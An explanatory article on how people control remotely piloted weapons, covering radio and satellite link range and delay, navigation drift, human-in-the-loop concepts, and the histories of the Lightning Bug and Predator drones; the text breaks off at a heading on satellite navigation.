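# Human Control of Remotely Piloted Weapons: Radio Links, Satellites and Satellite Navigation

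## How a person controls a distant weapon

A remotely piloted weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board, whose movements and weapons a person controls from elsewhere. Most people call the aircraft drones, but that word also covers unarmed reconnaissance aircraft and aircraft that fly a fixed programme without a pilot. American forces flew unmanned reconnaissance aircraft over Vietnam from 1964. By 2012 at least 76 countries had remotely piloted aircraft, up from about 41 in 2004, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments* (2014), a study by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre. Fewer than a dozen of those countries had models that could carry weapons.

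"Unmanned" describes only the vehicle. The aircraft still needs a pilot, an operator for its cameras and weapons, mission commanders, intelligence analysts and maintenance crews, so JAPCC considers the word a misnomer. The term "unmanned system" is still used for any military machine with nobody aboard, however people control it.

Whether people control a distant weapon depends on what they can know, decide and stop from where they sit, and on what the weapon does when it loses its connection to them or no longer has a correct position fix. Fairly simple physics determines much of this.

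### The control cycle

Suppose an aircraft is circling 4,500 metres above a road, filming a truck driving along it. A computer on board compresses the video, adds the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and sends everything to a transmitter. The data link, a two-way connection, carries it to a ground control station, where the crew watch the slightly delayed video. They have to work out what the truck is, who may be in it and whether they are allowed to attack it, and they may consult commanders or analysts elsewhere. If they act, their command travels back over the link, and the aircraft turns, moves its camera or releases a missile. The camera films the result, and the cycle repeats.

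*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) describes the same cycle using the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed to analyse air combat. Signal delays make the crew both observe and act late, and the truck keeps moving during those delays and while the crew think. At 60 km/h it covers about 17 metres a second, so with a one-second delay in each direction, it is about 33 metres past where the crew saw it when even an instant command reaches the aircraft.

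The cycle depends on communications to connect the crew to the machine, and on navigation to locate the machine and the things in its picture. To calculate the map coordinates of a truck on the screen, a computer combines the aircraft's position with the direction of the camera and the distance to the ground. If the aircraft's recorded position is wrong by 300 metres, the truck's coordinates will be too, and a one-degree error in the camera's direction adds nearly 90 metres at a distance of five kilometres. A crew can tolerate such errors when it guides a missile onto the truck by watching the picture, but not when it sends a bomb to a set of coordinates.

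The radio link and navigation can fail independently. An aircraft may lose contact with its crew, a condition called lost link, while still having an accurate position. It then follows a procedure that someone chose beforehand, such as circling until the signal returns or flying home. Because flying home requires a known position, the response to a lost link usually depends on navigation. An adversary who can disrupt both leaves the aircraft with very little information to guide it.

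### How far a radio link reaches

The simplest data link is a direct radio connection between two antennas. At the frequencies that carry video, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them, which is why engineers speak of line of sight. A right-angled triangle between the antenna, the centre of the Earth and the point where the signal grazes the surface gives the distance to that point as roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius and h the antenna's height. The atmosphere normally bends radio waves a little downwards, so they reach about 15 per cent further than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is. Adding the horizon distances of the two antennas gives

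d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the heights in metres. ATIS's *radio horizon range (RHR)*, a glossary entry from an American telecommunications standards body, has the same relation in nautical miles.

For the aircraft at 4,500 metres and a ground antenna 10 metres high, the square roots are 67.1 and 3.2, and the range is about 290 km. Nearly all of this comes from the aircraft's height. Raising the ground antenna from 10 to 40 metres would add only 13 km, while a descent to 500 metres would cut the range to about 105 km. Over perfectly smooth ground, a small drone 50 metres up, with its operator's antenna at 2 metres, has a horizon of about 35 km. If the drone descends to 5 metres, the horizon falls to 15 km.

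Planners count on less range than the formula gives, because it assumes smooth ground and an adequate signal. Hills, buildings and trees can block the signal. It also weakens with the square of the distance, and depends on the transmitter's power and on whether the aircraft's own body gets in the way as it banks. Planners have to leave a margin for bad weather and for jamming, in which an adversary transmits noise to mask the signal. NATO's classification of unmanned aircraft, which JAPCC reproduces, gives a normal mission radius of 200 km for tactical aircraft flying at up to 10,000 feet, where the formula yields about 240 km with a 10-metre antenna. For hand-launched aircraft flying at up to 3,000 feet, NATO's figure is 25 km, while the formula gives well over 100 km. These small aircraft operate well short of the horizon, likely because they have weak transmitters and small batteries.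 For the Predator, a much larger American aircraft, Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability* puts the range of the direct link at about 100 nautical miles, or 185 km.

### What a satellite relay adds

A satellite lets the crew work from beyond the horizon because it has a line of sight to both ends of the link, even when they have none to each other. Communications satellites have traditionally used geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where a satellite circles once a day and so stays at the same point in the sky. A ground antenna can therefore stay pointed at it without moving. The distance causes a delay, because a signal that goes up and comes down again covers at least 71,572 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light.

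The delay is longer when the satellite is low in the sky. *Enhancing TCP Over Satellite Channels using Standard Mechanisms* (Allman, Glover and Sanchez, 1999) gives 0.279 seconds for a message between stations at the edge of the satellite's view, or 0.558 seconds for a message and its reply. Better equipment will not reduce these delays, because they consist only of the signal's travel time.

Satellites in low orbit avoid most of the signal delay. One at 550 km directly overhead adds less than four milliseconds each way. But a low satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service needs a large number of them and an antenna that can switch from one to the next.

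| Path of the signal | Distance travelled one way | Delay one way | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio at 290 km | 290 km | 0.001 s | 0.002 s |
| Low satellite at 550 km, overhead | 1,100 km | 0.004 s | 0.007 s |
| Low satellite at 550 km, on the horizon | about 5,400 km | 0.018 s | 0.036 s |
| Geostationary satellite, overhead | 71,572 km | 0.24 s | 0.48 s |
| Geostationary satellite, edge of view | 83,512 km | 0.28 s | 0.56 s |

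Real links are slower than this because compressing video, encrypting it and passing it through ground networks take time. Starlink (2025), the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, reported a median round trip of 25.7 milliseconds for its customers in the United States at busy hours. *A multifaceted look at Starlink performance*, a research presentation based partly on 19.2 million speed tests in 34 countries, found medians of about 40 to 50 milliseconds. The trip to the satellite and back accounts for only a small part of either total. For military aircraft controlled by satellite from thousands of miles away, Thirtyacre gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, or up to two seconds between moving the stick and seeing the aircraft respond.

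The effect of a delay depends on the task. Thirtyacre had 29 experienced fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with six different delays, including zero, and scored their position relative to the opponent from −1 (directly in front, the worst position) to 1 (directly behind). In fast head-on engagements, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble holding their speed. A dogfight is the extreme case, and a crew watching a parked vehicle would hardly notice the same delay.

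The delay in a satellite link makes landing difficult but not impossible. *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* (Milliman) describes how US Navy engineers crashed simulated Predators and Pioneers, a smaller reconnaissance drone, hundreds of times to find the delay at which operators lose control. For a long time, a crew near the runway controlled takeoff and landing by direct radio and handed the aircraft over for the rest of the flight. However, SatNews (2024) reported that a US Marine Corps squadron had launched and recovered an MQ-9A, the Predator's larger successor, entirely by satellite link.

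### Knowing where the machine is

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in the vehicle's motion and gyroscopes measure its rotation. From a known starting point, a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get position, but measurement errors add up too. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, teaching material from the US Air Force Academy, gives the example of an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared, about a five-hundredth of the pull of gravity. The resulting position error grows with the square of time (½at²), reaching 36 metres after one minute and 900 metres after five. Gyroscope errors affect position less directly and can be worse. If the computer has the vehicle's tilt wrong by a tenth of a degree, it counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration, which has almost as large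 an effect as the accelerometer error.

How quickly an inertial navigation system drifts depends heavily on the quality of its sensors. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found that a system built from small, cheap sensors had an average error of more than 150 metres after 60 seconds. Adding magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field, reduced the error to about 5 metres. The textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology* gives about one nautical mile of drift per hour as typical of a commercial aircraft's system. A large drone that can carry such a system may find its way back to the right district after an hour without outside help. A cheap drone with cheap sensors is lost within minutes unless it has another way to navigate.

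Satellite navigation supplies the outside reference that stops the drift. Satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) orbit at 20,200 km, and each one broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver notes when each signal arrives, and the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to that satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix a point in space if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and the error of that clock stretches or shrinks every measured distance by the same amount. Each measurement therefore has the form

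measured distance = true distance + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b the unknown error of the receiver's clock. The receiver must find four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, and so it needs four satellites, as TU Delft's *Reader on GPS positioning* explains.

Satellite navigation depends on accurate timing. A clock error of one microsecond in a satellite puts the measured distance out by about 300 metres. University of Twente's *Errors in Absolute positioning* uses this figure to show why ground stations monitor the satellites' atomic clocks so closely. The same sensitivity makes spoofing possible, because imitation signals with slightly altered timing can make a receiver compute a false position. Jamming is cruder and easier, because the genuine signals are very faint after travelling 20,000 km. Most military aircraft combine satellite and inertial navigation. GPS corrects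 the inertial system every second or so, and the inertial system continues alone when GPS drops out.

GPS receivers pick up signals but do not transmit any, and nobody can steer an aircraft through GPS. A drone with working satellite navigation but no data link can calculate its position to within a few metres, but its crew cannot control it.

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that GPS does not work below the surface and ordinary radio links fail within metres. Very low frequencies penetrate further but carry far too little data for video. Sound travels well in water, but acoustic links also carry little data, and at about 1,500 metres a second a message takes nearly seven seconds to cover 10 km. An underwater vehicle can trail a cable, as many torpedoes do, or come up occasionally to fix its position and exchange messages. Otherwise it navigates by inertial sensors and mostly follows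 instructions people gave it before it dived. For long periods nobody can see what it is doing or call it back, unlike a remotely piloted aircraft in normal operation.

### Steering, setting waypoints and supervising

The National Academies' *Control Technologies*, a chapter by an American scientific committee, uses "control" for everything from the feedback circuits that move an aircraft's control surfaces to a change of strategy mid-mission. The feedback circuits are on board and have to react many times a second, while a change of strategy can wait for minutes. People can take over at almost any level in between, and that level determines how good a link they need.

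A pilot who steers by hand holds a stick and corrects the aircraft's path continuously, which keeps the pilot busy and requires an unbroken link with little delay. A pilot who sets waypoints enters coordinates, and an autopilot flies from one to the next, so a delay of a second scarcely matters and a break of a minute may not either. A supervisor does even less, watching for trouble and changing the orders when necessary while the machine carries out a task, perhaps alongside several others. The review *Human Factors of UAVs* notes that full automation can prevent an operator from intervening quickly. Some aircraft let the crew switch modes in flight; the Pioneer offered manual, mixed and automatic control.

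Human control of weapons mainly concerns who selects targets and uses force, and the amount of automation in the flying is a poor guide to this. An aircraft may fly itself from takeoff to landing but be unable to release a missile until a person presses a button. An operator might also steer a drone by hand for an hour, then leave the last seconds of the attack to software that follows a marked target.

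### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats commonly describe a person's role in the use of force by its place in a loop. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. An autonomous weapon system, usually defined as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation, may have a person on the loop or out of it.

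If the link breaks, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one that needs only the absence of a veto can still fire, and the human on the loop can no longer stop it, unless its designers have made it hold fire when it loses contact. Delay can also prevent a veto, though less visibly. A veto works only if the weapon allows more time than it takes for the picture to reach the supervisor, for the supervisor to understand it and for the order to travel back. With one second of delay each way and three seconds of thought, that takes five seconds, so the supervisor cannot stop a weapon that strikes four seconds after choosing its target.

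The same aircraft may also operate under more than one control arrangement. In 2014, JAPCC recommended that a person deliberately decide on every weapon release against targets that require approval through the military's formal targeting process, but that an aircraft under attack be allowed to fire back automatically. It declined to recommend automated attack.

Much of the diplomatic argument is now about another phrase, *meaningful human control*. Roughly, it means that people keep enough knowledge, judgement and power to intervene when force is used. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, in a report on British policy, and governments and campaigners still disagree about what it requires. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they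 have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training make effective control possible.

This kind of control does not require the person to be close by or to see the target directly. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows the target only through sensors and computers, and computers guide the missile, but they still consider the pilot to have meaningful control. A drone crew on another continent could also have such control, but they would have to know enough about the truck on the road, and the link would have to hold long enough for their decision to take effect.

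## Drones before satellites: the Lightning Bug in Vietnam, 1964–1975

The US Navy used remotely piloted weapons in combat twenty years before the first American drones flew over Vietnam. Its TDR-1 was an expendable aircraft that carried a bomb and had a television camera in the nose. A ground crew launched it by radio, then passed control to an operator in an airborne Avenger torpedo bomber, who watched the picture and steered the drone into its target. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that a unit in the Solomon Islands launched 50 of them over two months in 1944 and scored 31 hits on anti-aircraft sites, bridges, airfields and grounded ships. The website Pacific Wrecks counts 61 launches, which would lower the success rate from 62 to 51 per cent.

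Before television, a controller had to keep the drone in sight. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a control aircraft guided a television drone into a target ship from 50 km away in an April 1942 test. In a July 1944 test, the control planes stayed at least six to eight miles from their drones, according to the unit's war diary, quoted by Pacific Wrecks. Three of the four drones hit the target, and the fourth overshot it by about ten feet. The controller's five-inch screen showed a crude green picture, which Smithsonian Magazine considers good enough for spotting ships on the horizon.

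The controller had to fly along with the drone because the picture and the commands both travelled by direct radio. A ground station with an antenna 10 metres high would have lost contact with a drone flying at 100 metres after about 54 km, even over smooth sea. The Avenger's crew could see the target and correct the drone's course almost until impact, but they had to follow the drone most of the way to the enemy.

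The drones of the Vietnam War flew much further from their controllers, but for most of the war nobody could see what was in front of the drones.

### From target drone to reconnaissance aircraft

The Lightning Bug began as the Firebee, a small jet that Ryan Aeronautical built as a target for American gunners and fighter pilots. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, whose trial embarrassed the United States for months. Unmanned aircraft offered a way to avoid such a crisis. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) reports that Ryan received just over $1 million in February 1962 to turn four Firebees into camera aircraft. The money came from the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency whose name was also classified.

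Ryan called the result the Model 147. The first version navigated with a timer and a gyrocompass, and its crew had to allow for the wind before the flight. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, began sending an improved version over China in August 1964 and soon over North Vietnam. The first seven missions brought back two reels of film.

The Air Force tested armed versions of the drone in the 1970s, but in the war it used Lightning Bugs for photography, electronic eavesdropping, decoy flights and dropping leaflets. Controlling one therefore meant controlling where it flew and what it photographed. Other people decided later whether to bomb anything in the photographs.

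### A mission from launch to film

A DC-130, a modified Hercules transport, carried the drones under its wings to a launch point, often off the North Vietnamese coast. Its crew included two launch control officers, an airborne control officer and a technician, according to an article by the retired intelligence officer Carl Schuster on HistoryNet. People could change a drone's route or cancel its flight until the DC-130 released it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a launch aircraft was already taxiing with two programmed drones when the Air Force's chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, had the mission stopped to keep the new drones secret.

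Once released, the drone flew a preset route of up to 1,300 miles. The crew of the DC-130 could monitor one drone at a time, using instrument readings but no picture. Early versions could carry out only preprogrammed manoeuvres. From 1966 a microwave link allowed an officer on the DC-130 to make limited corrections while the drone was in line of sight. Out of line of sight, the drone continued along its route.

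The Firebee target drone depended on constant radio commands. If it lost the signal, according to HistoryNet, it repeated its last command or flew straight until it ran out of fuel. The Lightning Bug, the reconnaissance version, needed no signal for most of its flight, so losing contact was expected, which is unusual by later standards. One high-altitude model made sharp evasive turns automatically when its equipment detected a missile or fighter radar tracking it.

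The danger was that nobody could correct a serious fault. The most extreme case was a different drone, the Lockheed D-21, which flew at more than three times the speed of sound. On its first mission over China, in November 1969, its guidance failed and it flew on until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. An aircraft that could send a D-21 a self-destruct command was waiting in the recovery area, thousands of miles away.

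People could regain some control of a Lightning Bug near the end of its flight. If the ground unit at the recovery site made radio contact, it guided the drone in and opened its parachute. Otherwise the parachute opened when the fuel ran out. Hard landings and salt water damaged many drones, so from 1966 helicopters caught them in mid-air by hooking a small parachute above the main one. Ehrhard writes that 40 per cent of the drones were lost in early attempts, but that more than 98 per cent of attempts succeeded by 1972. HistoryNet reports 2,655 catches in 2,745 attempts over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with such a poor start unless the two sources define an attempt differently.

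A courier jet then took the film to a laboratory near Saigon. No one could see what the drone had flown over until technicians developed the film, and useful intelligence usually arrived days after it was requested. If the drone had missed its target, the only way to get the photographs was to send another drone.

Drones could transmit some information live. On 13 February 1966 the Air Force flew a drone over North Vietnam as bait for an SA-2, the type of missile that had brought down Powers. In the seconds before the missile destroyed it, the drone relayed the missile's guidance and fuse signals to a crewed aircraft at a safe distance. American engineers used these signals to build better jammers. But the radio links of the 1960s could not carry detailed photographs, especially from a distant aircraft flying low.

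### An error of three per cent

The Lightning Bug measured its speed over the ground with Doppler radar, which sent radio waves towards the ground and detected the change in frequency of the echoes. The navigation system combined this speed with a compass heading to add up the distance flown in each direction. Like inertial navigation, this method needs a known starting point and accumulates errors, but its error grows mainly with distance.

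Ehrhard gives a typical error of 3 per cent of the distance flown, a figure he takes from the U.S. Air Force's *Buffalo Hunter 1970-1972* (1973), a declassified history of the low-altitude flights. At worst, then,

position error ≈ error at launch + 0.03 × distance flown

After 400 miles, the second term alone is 12 miles, an error that a heading only 1.7 degrees off would produce. The first term could also be large, because the drone's starting position came from the DC-130, whose own navigation was accurate only to within a few miles.

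A navigation error of several miles mattered little when the drone took wide photographs from 50,000 feet. But North Vietnamese defences shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones in late 1965, and monsoon clouds hid the ground for much of the year. The Air Force began flying drones below 2,000 feet in 1966, and low flights were the main type of mission after 1967. At that height, the drone had to pass within half a mile to a mile of its target to get a useful photograph. Even from a perfect starting position, an error of 3 per cent of the distance flown could put it outside the one-mile limit after about 33 miles.

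The drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets, mainly because of navigation errors, according to Ehrhard. HistoryNet likewise reports that fewer than half of the low-level missions photographed their intended target. The two sources disagree about when navigation improved. HistoryNet reports that better inertial systems solved the problem from 1969, while Ehrhard describes persistent errors until 1972. Ehrhard's account is more convincing, since the Air Force was still paying for better navigation in the later models. Those improvements accounted for much of the rise in price from about $160,000 for the first low-altitude "S" drones to an average of $400,000.

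In 1972 the Air Force began using drones with LORAN, a system that finds a position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from fixed ground stations. It was accurate to within hundreds of feet, and the error did not grow during the flight. In December, when Hanoi was under cloud during the Linebacker II bombing campaign, Lightning Bugs flew 77 sorties and crewed RF-4C reconnaissance jets flew 12. The drones covered 93 per cent of the targets for which commanders wanted photographs of bomb damage. Better navigation was probably only part of the reason for the drones' success. Their crews had years of experience by then, and could send another drone to the same target if one failed to return.

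### Sorties and losses

HistoryNet counts 3,435 sorties over China and North Vietnam and 544 lost drones, or roughly one for every six sorties. Mechanical failures caused about a third of the losses, which leaves some 360 to enemy fire. Ehrhard puts combat losses at 200, out of more than 1,000 drones built. Both figures cover a long war in which the drones became much harder to shoot down. From 1970 to 1972, enemy defences destroyed only 2 or 3 per cent.

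Ehrhard points out that commanders would never have sent crewed aircraft on many of the drones' missions, so we can't assume that each drone lost had saved a pilot. The drones flew only about 3 per cent of American reconnaissance sorties during the war, and 12 per cent in 1972. Nearly 30 people worked directly on each mission, and the programme cost about $1.1 billion, excluding most operating expenses.

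### The first live pictures

In June 1972 the Air Force introduced a Lightning Bug with a television camera in its nose. The control officer on the DC-130, who had been flying the drone by instruments alone, could now recognise a landmark and correct its course. Ehrhard gives the link a range of 200 miles, which is plausible because a DC-130 at 6,000 metres has a radio horizon of about 240 miles to a drone at 300 metres. HistoryNet's figure of 600 nautical miles cannot be right for direct contact with a low-flying drone, because the DC-130 would have to be more than 60 km up.

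The Lightning Bug came under closer human control as it developed, rather than becoming more independent. In 1964 it followed a list of instructions that nobody could change during the flight. By 1972 a better radio link let a person see where some of the drones were going and steer them for part of the flight. The drone still depended on its preset instructions when it flew out of range or an enemy jammed the signal.

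The officer also had to know where the drone was. The Navy learned this after it began flying Lightning Bugs from the aircraft carrier *Ranger* in October 1969. The crew of an E-2 radar aircraft lost track of one and tried to fly it back to the ship without knowing its position. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed on the Chinese island of Hainan.

### Why unmanned aircraft stalled

The Air Force disbanded its drone group in 1979 and had no unmanned aircraft in regular service until it took over the Predator in the 1990s. Ehrhard argues that the lack of a cheap and reliable way to find an aircraft's position was "a powerful brake" on the technology. The Lightning Bug's missed targets are his best evidence, but other missions also needed accurate navigation. The Air Force wanted several drones to lay a corridor of chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, for bombers to fly through, but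 the drones could not reliably keep to the precise routes this required. Good inertial navigation systems were expensive, and the more a drone cost, the harder it was to justify sending it where it might not come back.

Engineers outside the Air Force were working on the same problem. Lyons, Bannister and Brown (1976), of the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley, presented a paper on navigating drones without complex specialised equipment at a 1975 conference in Norway on low-cost, medium-accuracy navigation.

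However, Ehrhard himself suggests that competition from satellites, crewed aircraft and missiles may have mattered even more. His accounts of the main projects after the first Lightning Bugs support this:

| Project | Intended use | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| D-21, flown over China 1969–71 | Photographing nuclear sites | All four missions failed; President Nixon stopped the flights; satellites improved |
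| Compass Arrow, 1966–74 | Photographing China from 80,000 feet | Five years' work for 20 aircraft at $250 million; same political decision; satellites |
| Compass Dwell, 1968–73 | Long flights along the Warsaw Pact's borders | European air traffic authorities would not allow regular flights |
| Compass Cope, 1971–77 | Finding Soviet radars from high altitude | Rising costs, two crashes, air traffic rules, equipment too heavy; the U-2 could do the job |
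| BGM-34C, 1975–79 | Reconnaissance, jamming and bombing in Europe | High cost, few sorties, difficult recovery, vulnerable data link |

Among the drone programs' failures, poor navigation directly caused only some of the D-21's. More accurate navigation would not have satisfied European air traffic controllers, who worried that an aircraft without a pilot could not see and avoid an airliner. It also would not have helped Compass Cope carry heavier equipment. Satellites could pass over a country without its permission, and by 1974 the National Reconnaissance Office had given up its aircraft and drones to concentrate on them. Cruise missiles took over part of the attack role, and they were simpler because they did not have to return.

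Launch and recovery added substantially to the cost of the BGM-34C, an improved Lightning Bug. Air Force planners calculated that 18 electronic warfare sorties a day would require eight DC-130s and 25 helicopters, at $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 F-4E fighters cost $25 million a year and could fly hundreds of sorties a day. LORAN had already improved navigation by this time, but its radio signals could be jammed, so it was not quite the reliable method Ehrhard has in mind.

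Arms control is a weaker explanation. Under the SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, an armed, air-launched drone with a range above 600 km counted as a cruise missile. If either country tested such a drone with weapons, every aircraft of that type counted. But in December 1977 an Air Force and Army study had already recommended cancelling the BGM-34C, and the Air Force closed its drone group three months before the treaty was signed. The treaty negotiations may have discouraged planners before then. A later treaty banned many ground-launched armed drones, but neither treaty prevented the Air Force from building unarmed reconnaissance drones.

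Ehrhard looked for cases of pilots obstructing drone projects and found no significant ones, though many people have blamed pilots who feared for their jobs. He was hardly neutral, since he was a retired Air Force colonel advising the service's chief of staff when he published the study, but the large sums the Air Force spent on drones in the 1970s support his conclusion.

The best evidence for his navigation argument may be the Condor, an experimental drone with a 200-foot wingspan that Boeing built in the 1980s. It took off, followed its waypoints and landed automatically, and once stayed up for 60 hours, all without GPS, but a production version might have cost $40 million. Accurate navigation was therefore possible before GPS, but few programmes could afford it. Poor navigation convincingly explains the Lightning Bug's missed photographs and part of the high cost of drones, but it is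 less convincing as the main reason the Air Force cancelled the later projects.

Even with better navigation, the data link would still have been vulnerable. The Air Force expected Soviet forces in Europe to jam it, and a low-flying drone would soon disappear below the horizon. To send back live pictures, the drone would have needed either high-flying relay aircraft, which Soviet defences might well shoot down, or a large constellation of satellites, whose cost Ehrhard calls "astronomical".

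## Predator over the Balkans: satellite link and satellite navigation combined

The CIA tried the relay aircraft first. During the war in Bosnia, which began in 1992, American reconnaissance satellites could provide only a few minutes of coverage a day, according to Strickland's *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*. In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb artillery bombarding civilians in Sarajevo, according to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014). The new CIA director, James Woolsey, wanted an unmanned aircraft that could circle over one place for hours and film it.

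The Pentagon's drone office proposed a project that would take more than a year and cost at least $100 million. Woolsey instead bought two Gnat 750s, light propeller aircraft from the Californian company General Atomics. One crashed in the desert during testing because of faulty flight software, and the agency ordered another. The project still took only about six months from development to flights over Bosnia.

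### The Gnat and its relay aircraft

The Gnat could stay in the air for 24 to 30 hours, but its radio link reached only as far as the horizon. CIA engineers had spent years testing a way to extend that range, using a second, crewed aircraft that kept within line of sight of both the drone and the ground station and relayed signals between them.

The relay aircraft, a Schweizer RG-8, could fly for eight hours but spent six of them getting to and from its station, according to the Federation of American Scientists fact sheet *General Atomic GNAT-750 Lofty View*. Each flight therefore gave the Gnat two hours of contact, and a full day of video would have taken twelve relay flights. By mid-1994 the CIA was considering buying more Gnats and using half of them as relays.

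When the relay was in place, Woolsey could sit in his office in Virginia and watch people crossing a bridge in Mostar. He could send messages to the ground station through an early chat program, but the crew who flew the drone were still in the region. Strickland, Woolsey's staff officer for the later Predator project, clearly admired the Gnat but concedes that its first deployment produced only "modest intelligence value".

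### A drone to fly by satellite

On 12 July 1993, after consulting Woolsey, Under Secretary of Defense John Deutch signed a memo that started work on a more capable military drone of the same class. According to the National Security Archive, the drone had to fly 500 miles from its launch point and stay over a target area for at least 24 hours, at 15,000 to 25,000 feet. It also had to carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors and send back pictures while its crew flew it by satellite.

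The distance of 500 miles (about 800 km) alone ruled out a direct radio link. For an aircraft at 25,000 feet, the radio horizon from a ground antenna 10 metres high is about 370 km, less than half that distance.

The Air Force had experimented with satellite links to aircraft long before. Johnson (2011), in *Air Force Research Laboratory Sensors Directorate Communications Branch History from 1960-2011*, describes tests in 1967 and 1968 with a four-engined C-121. It carried a 26-inch dish, a 10-kilowatt transmitter and a computer that used the aircraft's navigation data to work out where to point the dish. The dish lagged badly whenever the aircraft turned. Engineers sent voice and teletype messages from the aircraft to the ground, but in flight they never got the link working in the other direction, which a remote pilot would need to send commands.

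By the 1990s a steerable dish and its electronics could fit into a drone with an 85-horsepower engine. General Atomics won the contract in January 1994. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), the company lengthened the Gnat's body and wings, gave it a new engine and called the result Predator, which first flew on 3 July 1994. The dish sat in a bulbous nose, roughly where a crewed aircraft would have its cockpit. The Pentagon could use commercial satellites already in orbit, so it did not have to build the large constellation that Ehrhard considered unaffordable.

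### What the crew could see

Predator's crew worked in a trailer about nine metres long. The pilot had a throttle, a joystick, rudder pedals and the picture from a camera in the aircraft's nose. A second operator controlled the main cameras under the fuselage. The crew had three data links, C-band, Ku-band and UHF, whose capacities Air Combat Command lists. C-band and Ku-band are ranges of microwave frequencies, and UHF is a lower range that carries less data.

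| Link | Reach | Data rate | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-band, direct radio | About 100 nautical miles (185 km) | 4.5 megabits a second | Colour or infrared video, 30 frames a second |
| Ku-band, by satellite | Anywhere in the satellite's beam | 1.544 megabits a second | Video at 7 frames a second; radar images |
| UHF, by satellite | Beyond the horizon | 0.016 megabits a second | Single still frames |

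Air Combat Command's *Description*, another chapter of the same operating plan, gives the direct link a slightly longer range of 120 nautical miles. The crew used this link for takeoff and landing.

The UHF link was adequate for sending commands but almost useless for following anything that moved. At seven frames a second, the Ku-band link could carry at most about 220,000 bits per frame. The UHF link would have needed 14 seconds to send a frame that size, and in that time a truck driving at 60 km/h would have gone another 230 metres. Crews seldom used the UHF link and regarded it as an emergency backup.

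On the Ku-band link, crews could follow a truck, but they received only seven pictures a second, and with a delay. Camera operators had to move the camera differently to allow for the slower link. Only this link could carry images from Predator's radar, which worked through cloud, so a crew close enough to use direct radio had better video but no radar images.

Commands take up far less capacity than pictures. The Air Force planned a direct link for Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone, with 200 kilobits a second for commands going up and more than a thousand times as much, 274 megabits a second, for data coming down. A link can therefore become too poor to show the crew what is happening but still carry their commands.

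Because of the delay in the satellite link, the plan was to use it for flight control only on the journeys to and from the target area. So the aircraft presumably circled on autopilot once it arrived, while the crew concentrated on the cameras.

Even with a satellite link, Predator's crew still had to work from the region. A satellite can concentrate its power in a narrow "spot beam", which allows the aircraft to use a smaller dish and a weaker transmitter. Predator depended on such a beam, about 1,500 nautical miles across, and both the aircraft and the ground terminal had to be inside it. The Air Force kept the whole system at the airfield the aircraft flew from: four aircraft, the control trailer, a satellite terminal with a 5.5-metre dish, and 65 people. One trailer could control only one aircraft at a time, so the crew could not launch a replacement until the first aircraft returned,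 which left gaps in coverage.

Predator also had no recorder on board, so whatever its cameras captured while the link was down was lost. The Lightning Bug had carried its film home even after hours without contact.

### From Albania to Hungary

The first Predators flew over the former Yugoslavia from Gjadër in Albania between July and November 1995. They probably had only the UHF satellite link for most of that time, since Air Combat Command expected the Ku-band equipment in late 1995. The Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office's *UAV Annual Report FY1996* (1996) dates the first Ku-band mission to the fiscal year that began in October 1995. Documents from the time are more reliable on this point than Johnson, who writes that the early aircraft used X-band, another microwave range, and that the Ku-band upgrade came in 2001.

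In March 1996 the drones moved to Taszár in Hungary. Sarajevo is about 285 km away, well beyond the planned range of the direct link, so the crews needed the satellite for much of their work. Predators flew 159 missions totaling 1,169 hours in support of operations in Bosnia that fiscal year, an average of just over seven hours each, although Deutch had asked for 24 hours over the target. The National Security Archive reports that Army commanders complained the aircraft didn't fly often enough. Air Combat Command blamed the weather and suggested bringing the unit home for the winter.

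The audience for the video grew quickly. The military first sent it to headquarters over a classified network at about 512 kilobits a second, but commanders found the quality too poor. The military then set up a satellite broadcast that many sites in Europe and the United States could receive at once. Far more people could then see what the crew saw, but the broadcast gave them no control over the aircraft or its camera.

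### Satellite navigation

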